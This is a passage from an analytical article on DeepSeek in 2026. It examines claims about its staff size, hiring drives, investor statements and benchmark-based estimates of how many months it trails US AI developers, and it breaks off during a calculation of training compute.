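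Yet Liang did care about speed. Asked what would ultimately separate AI companies, he put cost first and time second, and said that being a few months earlier or later made a difference, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to stay behind.

The numbers are harder to reconcile than the attitudes. If the managers measured the lag as Liang did, they thought DeepSeek had already reached the level he had named as a goal three weeks earlier, although it had released no new model in between. They must have measured it differently, or the figure in the June notes was not the managers' own. Someone could also have mentioned six months as a hope, which McCarty then remembered as a fact.

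Liang was also addressing investors, which gave him a reason to promise progress that managers receiving a visitor did not have. His target therefore deserves the most skepticism of anything in the transcript. His admissions deserve more trust, because it did not obviously help him to tell investors that DeepSeek might be two years behind, could not overtake US companies across the board and would not charge as much as it could.

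The second reading is better, mainly because it requires only that two managers sounded calm about a lag their founder called bearable. For the first to be right, they must have wanted something different from what he wanted, and McCarty recorded nothing they said to that effect. The transcript supports Digg's headline no more than the notes did.

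## Staff numbers and hiring

McCarty wrote that DeepSeek had 300 staff and that they "don't care to scale further just yet". Whether DeepSeek wanted to grow is easier to test than whether it was content to trail, because a company that wants more staff has to advertise. The staff figure is probably about right, but the lack of interest in growing is hard to reconcile with what DeepSeek was already doing when he visited.

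### How many people worked there

The latest staff figure attributed to DeepSeek's management is 160, which Liang gave in early 2025. Liu repeated it on 8 September 2026 in *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* and added that the company had not disclosed a more recent one.

Apart from McCarty's, the later figures come from journalists. *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026) cites the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. *DeepSeek成立以来规模最大扩招，意味着什么？* (Jiang Fan, 2026) relies on a person close to the company. *DeepSeek一口气扩招150人！0个AI研究岗* (Meng Chen, 2026) gives only a broad range.

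| Date | Staff | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 160 | Liang, as Yicai reported |
| Early 2025 | about 150 in the "core team" behind R1 | Global Times, without a source |
| V4's release, April 2026 | more than 300 | Jiemian, as Global Times reported |
| 10 June 2026 | 300 | McCarty |
| 26 June 2026 | never more than 200 | a person close to DeepSeek |
| 8 September 2026 | 300 to 500 | QbitAI, without a source |

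Jiemian and McCarty agree on the number, but they may not be independent sources. Tao does not say when Jiemian's report came out, so Jiemian could have taken the number from McCarty's post, or McCarty could have read Jiemian's report before his visit.

The figure of 200 conflicts with both. Jiang Fan's source added that more than half the staff worked on algorithms, and that over a hundred people could share one technical document and see what the others were doing. The source was probably thinking of the people who build the models, and may not have counted office staff, interns or those who keep the service running. If 200 people in a company of 300 built models, the figures of 200 and 300 would both be right. The source may also have been repeating an old number.

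The author lists of DeepSeek's technical reports are a possible check on staff numbers that does not depend on anyone's memory, though they are better for estimating the size of the research team than of the whole staff. Each list names the contributors to one piece of work, so it can omit recent recruits and people in finance, law or customer-facing jobs. It can also include interns and people who have since left. Studies that trace the careers of those authors have the same gaps.

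McCarty's comparison with Anthropic holds up. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes its figure from the company's registration filing and dates it to 30 September. 5,300 is almost 18 times 300 and more than ten times the top of Meng Chen's range. The comparison would have been wrong in June only if Anthropic had fewer than 3,000 staff then and grew by more than three quarters in under four months.

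DeepSeek's small staff was less unusual among Chinese developers. *DeepSeek今年将扩招到1000人* (Baijing Shiyanshi, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI had about 300 people and added nobody after the success of its Kimi K3 model. Zhipu (Z AI) had 883 employees, according to its 2025 prospectus. Moonshot's example suggests that a Chinese developer could stay at about 300 people and still compete, so a small staff is weak evidence that a company is content to trail.

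If the figures of 160 and 300 are both right, DeepSeek nearly doubled its staff in about fifteen months, while it had a reputation for not wanting to grow. When the team numbered 160, Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Deepseek 'clearly not interested' in scaling up*, which is very close to what McCarty wrote later. The article was about DeepSeek's preference for developing new models over expanding its commercial products, which evidently didn't stop it from hiring.

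### How the small company worked

Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek had almost no organisation. It set no performance targets and held no appraisals. He said an unwritten, shared vision kept people working together.

For a large joint task such as releasing V4, the company gave everyone a part of the job. Liang called this *zuo zhengshi*, roughly "doing the proper work", and wanted it to take up no more than half of anyone's time. Staff spent the rest of their time on research they chose themselves. They did not have to consult anybody if an idea needed little computing power, but they could run a larger experiment only if the company could spare the machines.

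Liang said that people under pressure do not explore. He said staff seldom worked overtime, which matches one Hacker News reader's recollection of the company. They also had less to do than their counterparts elsewhere, because DeepSeek took on few projects. It left many of its products unfinished. Liang said a handful of people could maintain the paid service for developers, with no sales or customer-service staff.

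He also saw an advantage in the company's size. He argued that cutting the cost of running a model takes more people than a very small start-up has and more coordination than a large company can easily manage, and that DeepSeek was at the "sweet point" between the two.

Liang said that half the company, including half of its most important researchers, was labelling data, which means writing or checking the examples used to teach a model what a good answer looks like. He said that expert labelling costs as much in China as in the United States, and that DeepSeek could not pay for it on an American scale. He may have been speaking loosely about the share of staff, since he introduced it with "you could also think of it as". But if it was even roughly right, about 150 of 300 people were labelling. Even people who like a small company would then have a reason to want it to grow, because some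 of its best researchers were doing work that a larger company could have given to others.

### Keeping the staff

A small team also suffers more when people leave. Luo Fuli, a key contributor to V3, joined the electronics company Xiaomi late in 2025 to lead its AI models. GMT Eight's *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) reports that DeepSeek sought outside money partly because it had lost several prominent researchers. Liang told investors that the funding round had greatly reduced the risk of departures, because staff now held valuable share options. He expected most of the staff to stay if the most important and longest-serving people did.

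According to GMT Eight, he also told investors at the May meeting that they could put money in only if they promised not to recruit DeepSeek's employees or encourage them to start rival companies. The story came from a media platform affiliated with 36Kr, a Chinese business news company, and nobody had independently verified it.

The leaked transcript does not contain this condition, but one sentence is incomplete where it might have been. Just after calling a stable team DeepSeek's only essential interest, Liang says the company is glad to help others, on condition that people do not do something, but the sentence breaks off before it is clear what. He then repeats that "on this premise" DeepSeek would help anyone, even its competitors. A request not to poach staff would fit well there, although the surviving words do not prove that he made one.

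Such a condition would have made sense because Tencent, one of the largest backers, had hired its chief AI scientist from OpenAI and had reportedly recruited two developers from ByteDance. But binding the investors would not stop other companies from making offers, and Xiaomi, ByteDance and Alibaba were not among the named backers of the first round.

### The hiring drives

When asked at the same May meeting how many staff he planned to have and how he would organise them, Liang gave no number but assumed DeepSeek would grow. As it added people, he said, some departments would need a strict hierarchy, while others could stay loose and flat. He said he was already making the change because a lot of work could not move forward without it.

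Recruitment had also started. Cui Tianyi joined in March to lead a new team called Harness, which builds coding agents and measures its work against Anthropic's Claude Code. The team published its own hiring notice in May, before McCarty's visit, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek计划所有部门扩招一倍，还开放了一个特别岗位*. Liu also reports that a few days before the company-wide announcement, Cui wrote that his team was very short of people and that he was interviewing every day.

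DeepSeek made that announcement on 25 June, fifteen days after McCarty's post, and said it was working to "at least double the size of every department". Jiang Fan calls this the company's largest public recruitment since its founding. The notice listed 33 kinds of job in seven categories, including deep learning research, training software, product management and office functions. It did not include the total number of openings, and DeepSeek could hire several people for each kind of job.

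Some of the jobs were in areas where a small research company would have few staff. Liu describes posts for designing and running data centres, in locations including Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, and for product managers to oversee training data in medicine, law and less widely spoken languages. Those managers might relieve some of the researchers who were labelling data. DeepSeek also invited applications from people of "extraordinary abilities" with any professional background, and treated experience of founding a company as an advantage. Xu (2026), in *DeepSeek on hiring spree*, stressed that the company wanted newcomers and not only AI specialists. Interns could apply for every job.

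On 7 September Cui advertised about 150 more posts, nearly as many as the company's entire staff in early 2025. He called the demand unprecedented. He said DeepSeek needed engineers to upgrade, maintain and rewrite the systems behind its models because the amounts of data, machines, training runs, tests, users and requests were all rising sharply, and in computing a large increase in anything makes a system far more complex. This is believable given the number of users, which Liu cites as an estimated 129 million a month in June, or about 430,000 for each of 300 employees.

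Meng Chen pointed out that none of the 150 posts was in AI research. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Tao that DeepSeek was turning from a small research organisation into a large-scale service provider. On that view, DeepSeek might hire all 150 people just to serve its customers, without getting closer to the frontier.

Some of the engineers would work on DSec, the platform on which DeepSeek trains its agents, so their work could improve the models as well as the service. An agent learns by attempting tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where its mistakes do no harm. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek再度大规模招人* that DSec runs many thousands of sandboxes and that DeepSeek was using them to develop its next generation of models. The engineers would have to change every layer of the platform to make it faster and more reliable, and according to the advertisement,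 they would find no existing solutions to copy.

Cui mainly wanted people with two to ten years' experience, though he also welcomed new graduates. DeepSeek had previously preferred less experienced staff. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* cites a headhunter who said the company looked for people with three to five years' experience at most, and quotes Liang's view that real innovation often comes from people without "baggage". The difference may have more to do with the work than with a change of mind about talent, since inexperience may help in looking for a new model design but is less useful in rebuilding a system that millions of people depend on.

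The only overall target comes from an unnamed investor, who told Baijing Shiyanshi that DeepSeek aimed to have 1,000 staff in 2026. Growing from 300 in late June would have meant adding more than 110 people a month, compared with about nine a month between early 2025 and V4's release. The target is therefore better evidence of what DeepSeek was telling investors than of how large it would be by December.

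Baijing Shiyanshi also reports that by September DeepSeek was recruiting to make up for its weakness in post-training, the later stages of training that turn a general model into a useful assistant or agent. DeepSeek had put little into post-training because Liang had considered it work for big companies. The company would have had less reason to recruit for it if it had been content with its position.

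Hiring continued through the autumn. On 27 October, iFeng Tech's *知情人士：DeepSeek大举扩充团队，梁文锋长期在北京租房住* (2026) cited several insiders who described a rapid expansion. One person close to DeepSeek said the company was presenting investors with a growth plan that included a much larger team. On 30 November, Weilai Zhuangbeiku's *DeepSeek全部门翻倍招人，AI人才缺口真这么大吗？* (2026) reported that DeepSeek was still recruiting for work on agents that do office tasks or operate computer programs. Weilai Zhuangbeiku is a commentary account and a weak source, but its claim fits the earlier reports. Neither article gives a headcount, so it is unclear how many of the advertised jobs DeepSeek had filled.

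### Whether the June claim was wrong

The phrase "don't care to scale further just yet" was wrong about DeepSeek's plans when McCarty published it. The Harness team was already recruiting, and Liang was reorganising the company to make room for more people. DeepSeek had probably also begun work on its June notice, since the 33 job descriptions, some for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, would take time to prepare.

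The two managers McCarty met would normally have known about the hiring plans, and had probably helped to make them. They headed data and infrastructure, and the June notice offered jobs in both fields, in both Hangzhou and Beijing. "Every department" also included theirs. The claim might still have been true of them, because Hangzhou may have felt calmer than the rest of the company. Most of the September posts were in Beijing, where iFeng Tech reports that Liang has long rented a home.

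Many observers connected the expansion with the new money. Zimubang's *大扩军之后，DeepSeek怎么走* (2026), a Chinese commentary, called recruitment the first clear signal from DeepSeek after the funding round. The money may well explain why the company could try to double every department at once. It does not explain why McCarty heard nothing about growth in June, because Liang had already described growth as settled when he spoke on 20 May. He was speaking to the people about to provide the money, so he could count on it.

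The managers may not have been free to discuss an unannounced hiring plan with a visitor, particularly while the company was completing a funding round. It would have been natural to say "We're in no hurry to grow" instead, and staff who valued a small company might have partly meant it, in which case "just yet" would be the most accurate part of McCarty's sentence.

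## How far behind test results put DeepSeek

When DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, its researchers estimated that the larger version, V4-Pro, trailed the frontier by about three to six months. A week later the US government's AI testing centre put the lag at about eight months. Their results for V4-Pro agree on most kinds of task, and most of the difference between the two estimates comes from three tests that DeepSeek had not reported.

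### DeepSeek's own estimate

DeepSeek's estimate of its lag covers only reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* compares V4-Pro at its highest reasoning effort with four US models. On standard reasoning tests, V4-Pro did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper infers a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months" from these results but shows no calculation.

Epoch AI's list of release dates allows a rough estimate of the lag. V4 came out 5.2 months after Gemini 3.0 Pro, 4.4 months after GPT-5.2, 2.1 months after Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.6 months after GPT-5.4. The lag is 2.1 months if counted from the first US model that did at least as well as V4-Pro, and 4.4 months if counted from the newest one that V4-Pro had overtaken. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 describes both methods and warns that the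 first underestimates the gap and the second overestimates it. The analyst prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's scores and compare the lines. DeepSeek could have used the first method to claim a lag of about two months, so the range it gave was modest.

The detailed scores are uneven. V4-Pro had the highest rating of any listed model in Codeforces programming contests, 3206 against 3168 for GPT-5.4. On SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes faults in real software, it came within 0.2 points of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But on Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored 38.3 per cent against 60.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on a test of factual recall it scored 57.9 against 75.6.

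DeepSeek also built a private test of 30 coding tasks from its engineers' own work, which no outside developer could have trained on. V4-Pro passed 67 per cent and Opus 4.5 passed 70 per cent, a difference of one task. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 exactly five months before V4, so the result put DeepSeek about five months behind Anthropic, near the top of the range DeepSeek had published.

DeepSeek may not have lagged on work in Chinese. Human graders compared V4-Pro with Opus 4.6 on 30 office tasks in Chinese, without knowing which model had written each answer, and V4-Pro won or drew 63 per cent of the comparisons.

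DeepSeek also asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model. Of these, 52 per cent said yes and 39 per cent leaned towards yes. This fits McCarty's impression that the team was pleased with its work, although developers can like their model and still want to catch up with rivals.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US standards agency. CAISI (2026) ran V4-Pro on cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings and gave it nine tests in computer security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

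To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has a capability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model has a 50 per cent chance of success when its capability equals the difficulty, and the chance approaches 100 per cent when its capability is much higher.

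Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer searches for the values that best explain the whole record of successes and failures. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high capability. Because the method estimates difficulty separately, it can compare two models even if they took partly different tests. CAISI's comparison over time drew on 35 models and 16 tests.

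CAISI then stretched the capability scale so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50 per cent chance means odds of 1 and a 75 per cent chance means odds of 3. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day before it, scored 1260. The difference is 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds on any one task should be higher by a factor of

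3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5.

CAISI labels the scores "Elo", after the chess rating system. In chess, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so 200 points multiply them by about 3.16. If CAISI used the chess scale and rounded 3.16 to 3, the factor is about 14.

GPT-5.5 has twelve times V4-Pro's odds of solving a task, which is different from solving twelve times as many tasks. If V4-Pro has a 50 per cent chance on some task, GPT-5.5 should have about 93 per cent, and if V4-Pro has 10 per cent, GPT-5.5 should have about 58. On a task that V4-Pro solves 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 can do only slightly better, so easy tests hide most of the gap.

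CAISI estimated the lag by plotting the scores of the best US and Chinese models against their release dates and fitting a line to each group. The US line was about eight months ahead. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before V4.

The scores' margin of error has little effect on the estimated lag. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, the best US score rose by 460 points in eight and a half months, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, V4-Pro's margin of 28 points either way changes the lag by about half a month. The choice of tests can change it by far more.

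### Where the two estimates part

The scores that CAISI published, in per cent except for the last row, show where V4-Pro kept up and where it did not.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software faults | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | olympiad and research science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | advanced science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
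| OTIS-AIME-2025 | competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | computer security | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Overall capability score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

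On the first six tests, V4-Pro averages 88 per cent, compared with 87 for Opus 4.6, which was then two and a half months old, and 92 for GPT-5.5. From those results alone, DeepSeek's estimate would seem about right, or even too modest. But on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the security test, V4-Pro averages 41 per cent, compared with 56 for Opus 4.6 and 76 for GPT-5.5.

CAISI's weighting increases the influence of those three tests. CAISI weighted the five areas equally and split each area's weight equally among its tests. Applied to these nine tests, the rule gives the security test and ARC-AGI-2 a fifth of the total each, because each is the only test in its area. PortBench gets a tenth because it shares software engineering with SWE-bench Verified. Together the three tests carry half the weight, while each mathematics test carries a fifteenth. CAISI's weights put V4-Pro 20 percentage points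 behind GPT-5.5, compared with 14 in a plain average of the nine scores.

DeepSeek may have tuned V4-Pro for famous public tests, which would explain the pattern. V4-Pro did badly on both held-out tests in the set, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. But OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini has nearly the same profile in software engineering, with 73 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 41 per cent on PortBench. Unless OpenAI also tuned that model for SWE-bench Verified, PortBench may just be a harder test that separates the strongest models from the rest.

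The mathematics tests can't separate the models, because V4-Pro scored at least 96 per cent on all three. Near-parity there shows that V4-Pro can solve competition problems of that difficulty, but it is little evidence of how the models compare on harder ones. On the harder Apex test, V4-Pro scored more than 20 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro in DeepSeek's own results.

CAISI's method also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which implies that GPT-5.5 has the same advantage in odds over DeepSeek's model on every task. But the two models were level on one mathematics test and far apart in computer security, so the eight-month gap is an average over areas where DeepSeek had almost caught up and areas where it was much further behind.

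### Objections to CAISI's result

CAISI works for a government that wants US companies to stay ahead. A Hacker News reader, in the thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, pointed out that CAISI had made two of the tests with the largest gaps. The reader took this to mean that V4-Pro was less capable on unfamiliar tasks than on public tests. The reader also offered a less charitable reading, that US models had won on "benchmarks that only the US government can run", and would not have been surprised if Chinese testers had reached the opposite conclusion.

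The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the gap. V4-Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation made, and by almost the same margin on PortBench, the only test that is entirely CAISI's own. PortBench counts for a tenth of the total under CAISI's weights. CAISI also developed the security test, but from 285 challenges on a training platform built by Arizona State University.

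A tester could also run many tests and publish only those that favour its side. CAISI says it committed to its set of tests in advance. That would prevent it from choosing tests after seeing the scores, but it could still have chosen areas that suit US models from the start. A government agency has good reason to care about computer security, but someone else might reasonably give it less than a fifth of the weight. DeepSeek also chose which tests to report, and it made no comparable commitment.

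To check whether a faulty set-up was making V4-Pro look worse than it is, CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's own measurements, on GPQA-Diamond, and got 90 per cent against DeepSeek's 90.1. This shows that the model worked properly when answering questions. It is weaker evidence about agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps and the surrounding software matters more. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured 74 per cent for V4-Pro, 6.6 points below the 80.6 that DeepSeek measured in its own test software. Opus 4.6 lost only 1.8 points between the two sets of results.

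CAISI says its scores on that test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and limits on how much text a model may process. Those conditions seem to have lowered V4-Pro's score more than Opus 4.6's. Since PortBench and the security test also use agents, the same effect may have widened the gap on those tests. With agent software designed for it, V4-Pro might have been less than eight months behind.

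Another weakness of the security result is that CAISI ran V4-Pro on only part of that test and used the statistical model to estimate the full score, so a fifth of the weight rests on an estimate. A later test of another Chinese model still points the same way. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent. The British agency's participation makes national bias a less likely explanation for the gap.

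CAISI also published findings that favoured DeepSeek, calling V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It compared V4-Pro's cost on seven tests with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the closest US model in price and ability. V4-Pro was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. The weak areas of Chinese models have also varied in CAISI's tests. In its earlier evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI named mathematics as one of two areas where the model had hardly improved on DeepSeek's V3.1, but V4-Pro later nearly matched the best US model on CAISI's mathematics tests.

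Eight months is therefore the better estimate of DeepSeek's lag on unfamiliar, many-step work, and DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months is fair for problems like those in public tests. Its private coding test showed a lag of five months, which suggests that the upper end of that range is more accurate.

When McCarty published his notes on 10 June, V4-Pro was a month and a half older. That would raise CAISI's figure to about nine and a half months, within the 6 to 12 months that Liang mentioned to investors. McCarty's "about six months" was close to DeepSeek's published estimate but lower than CAISI's.

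### Other measurements

Outside reviewers suspected that DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months was, if anything, too short. ChinaTalk, in its review *DeepSeek V4*, accepted that V4 led the open Chinese models but said the gap with closed US models "feels further" than that. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, considered the estimate broadly consistent with a US lead over China of about seven months, and thought the true gap might be widening.

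Epoch AI also finds an average lag of seven months for Chinese models since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In its data, DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored just below o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI had released on 16 April that year. That is a lag of seven and a half months, close to what CAISI found for V4-Pro.

Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models is shorter, at four months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), published on 29 May, notes that the figure was three months the previous October. The average gap in score was eight points on Epoch's index. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that rate eight points take almost seven months. OpenAI needed eight and a half months to gain about eight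 points, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The same gap can therefore be four, almost seven, or eight and a half months, depending on how one converts points into time.

US progress came in steps, which explains much of this. The best public score on Epoch's index stayed at about 150 from GPT-5's release in August 2025 until Gemini 3.0 Pro raised it to 153 on 18 November. A model released on 24 April 2026 would have been eight and a half months behind if it scored just under 150, but just over five months behind if it scored 151, because Gemini 3.0 Pro was the first US model to beat that score. CAISI rated V4-Pro about level with GPT-5, so a small difference in scoring could easily have led two honest testers to estimates three months apart.

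Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out four days before V4, and DeepSeek considered V4-Pro roughly equal to it on agent tasks. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, which puts it five months behind. But Epoch's margin of error for that score extends down to 148.4, which would put it more than eight months behind.

Some comparisons give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which found a difference of 2.7 per cent between the best US and Chinese models. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figures of 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. By October the gap was about 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026).

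These percentages are consistent with a lag of several months. Epoch's eight-point gap is only 5 per cent of GPT-5.5's score of 158, but represents at least four months of progress. A percentage also depends on where a scale starts. If Epoch had set its zero 100 points higher, the same gap would be 14 per cent. The fall from 9 to 6 per cent on a single scale does suggest that Chinese developers were catching up in early summer, but Bloomberg's analysts credited Z AI and Moonshot, not DeepSeek.

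All these measurements leave out unreleased models. Tang Jie, a founder of Z AI, has argued that the gap is larger than it appears because US companies have models they haven't released. DeepSeek also finishes models before it releases them, so this lengthens the lag only if US companies hold theirs back for longer. Tang's view deserves some weight because he ran a competitor of those companies and had no obvious reason to flatter them, but it includes no estimate of the extra lag.

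### DeepSeek's models after V4

The April scores are for preview versions, which DeepSeek improved within months. Its *Change Log* records a new version of the smaller model, V4-Flash, on 31 July. DeepSeek kept the size and design of the April preview and repeated only the post-training. It reported that the new version was far better on agent tasks than the preview of V4-Pro, which uses nearly four times as many active parameters.

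If that is right, much of the April gap on agent tasks came from the last and cheapest part of training, and DeepSeek could close it without building a new model. But the comparison is hard to check because DeepSeek used its own agent software, two of the nine tests were internal, and others were newer versions of the tests in the April report. V4-Flash's 82.7 per cent on Terminal Bench 2.1, which measures work in a command-line interface, is not directly comparable with V4-Pro's 67.9 per cent on version 2.0.

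The finished V4-Pro followed on 13 August. DeepSeek (2026) promised "major Agent upgrades" and a setting that lets users choose how long the model reasons. On 10 September the company released V4.1-Flash, which scored 74.2 per cent on the DeepSWE software engineering test. V4-Flash had scored 54.4 per cent six weeks earlier. On 17 October the company updated V4.1-Flash again. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) quotes the company's claims of better test results, faster work and shorter answers.

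DeepSeek would have had little reason to release so many improvements so quickly if it had been satisfied with its position, but nearly all of them were to the small model. DeepSeek's list of releases, which runs to 13 November, contains no successor to the larger model, V4-Pro. The small models are cheap to run and good at coding, which many customers pay for, but the larger model's size helps with knowledge. In April, V4-Pro answered 57.9 per cent of questions correctly on the factual recall test, while the small model, V4-Flash, answered 34.1 per cent correctly.

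DeepSeek also lost its place as the leading open-weight developer. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model overtook both the October version of V4.1-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, dated 3 December. It uses an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. No open-weight DeepSeek model on the index scored higher than Kimi, so DeepSeek was at least three months behind.

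Raschka also calculates that R1, DeepSeek's most famous success, was 130 days (a little over four months) behind when it came out in January 2025. Counting back 130 days from its release gives 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-mini, one of its first reasoning models.

In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that open-weight models would catch up completely on 3 December 2026, the date of Raschka's estimate. Dborin didn't believe it, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed at just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was still about three months behind on Raschka's index, a smaller gap than Dborin's average.

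Other autumn estimates fall on both sides of that figure. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a report by Mozilla. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that Z AI's GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model in computer security, so DeepSeek's open models were at least that far behind in that field. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

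### What six months is worth when progress speeds up

A developer that trails its rivals has to keep improving to avoid falling further behind. GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score on Epoch's index in April 2026, at 159. By 23 October, two models had scored above 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. To keep its lag the same over those six months, a Chinese developer had to raise its score by roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

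The same lag can also stand for a larger difference in ability if progress accelerates. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can handle. It takes tasks that skilled people have completed, records how long they needed, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that length doubles every *T* months, a leader that is *L* months ahead can handle tasks longer by a factor of

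2^(L/T).

In 2025 METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a six-month lag means a 1.8-fold difference in task length (2^(6/7)). METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026. At that rate, the difference is 3.2-fold (2^(6/3.6)).

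| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.7 |

If the leader's best model can handle a task that takes a person 24 hours, the model of a company six months behind can handle tasks of about 13 hours at the slower rate, or about seven and a half hours at the faster rate. This assumes that the follower improves along the same curve as the leader, only later. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, so the factors may not hold for other kinds of work.

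The larger factor does not necessarily hurt the follower's business. A customer whose jobs take a person an hour can use either model and will probably choose the cheaper one. The larger factor matters more to a company that wants its models to help build their successors, because research involves long tasks. DeepSeek wanted its next model to be useful above all to its own developers, so accepting a six-month lag became a greater disadvantage over 2026, even if the lag never grew. To keep the leader's advantage at a factor of 1.8, DeepSeek would have had to cut the lag to about three months, the more ambitious of the two targets Liang gave investors.

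## How limited computing power produces a delay

Liang told investors that every difference between DeepSeek and the leading US companies, including in model quality, resulted from computing power. If he was right, DeepSeek did not choose to lag, and its staff's contentment was a way of coping with a shortage. His figures allow a rough estimate of the length of the delay such a shortage should cause.

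### The chips DeepSeek had

All of Liang's figures come from the leaked May transcript, and neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed them. He said the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, the generation that began with the H100 in 2022. Most had arrived in the previous month or two, and more were on the way, nearly all from Nvidia. Huawei had also allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 cards, which Liang considered equal to only 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series chips.

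He said the largest US model had about 800 billion active parameters, while the best Chinese ones had tens of billions. DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 Ascend 950s to train a model of that size, with none left for research. Zhang reports that Liang thinks the company could not afford this even if it spent its entire funding round on computing power.

US developers do not publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders can compare Liang's figure of 800 billion only with other guesses. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. That is about nine times V4-Pro's 49 billion, while Liang's figure is about sixteen times as many.

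The figure of 50,000 chips is easier to check. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token. Suppose the developer uses 60 tokens per active parameter, the ratio Nesov assumed for Opus. An 800-billion model then needs 48 trillion tokens and

6 × (8 × 10¹¹) × (4.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

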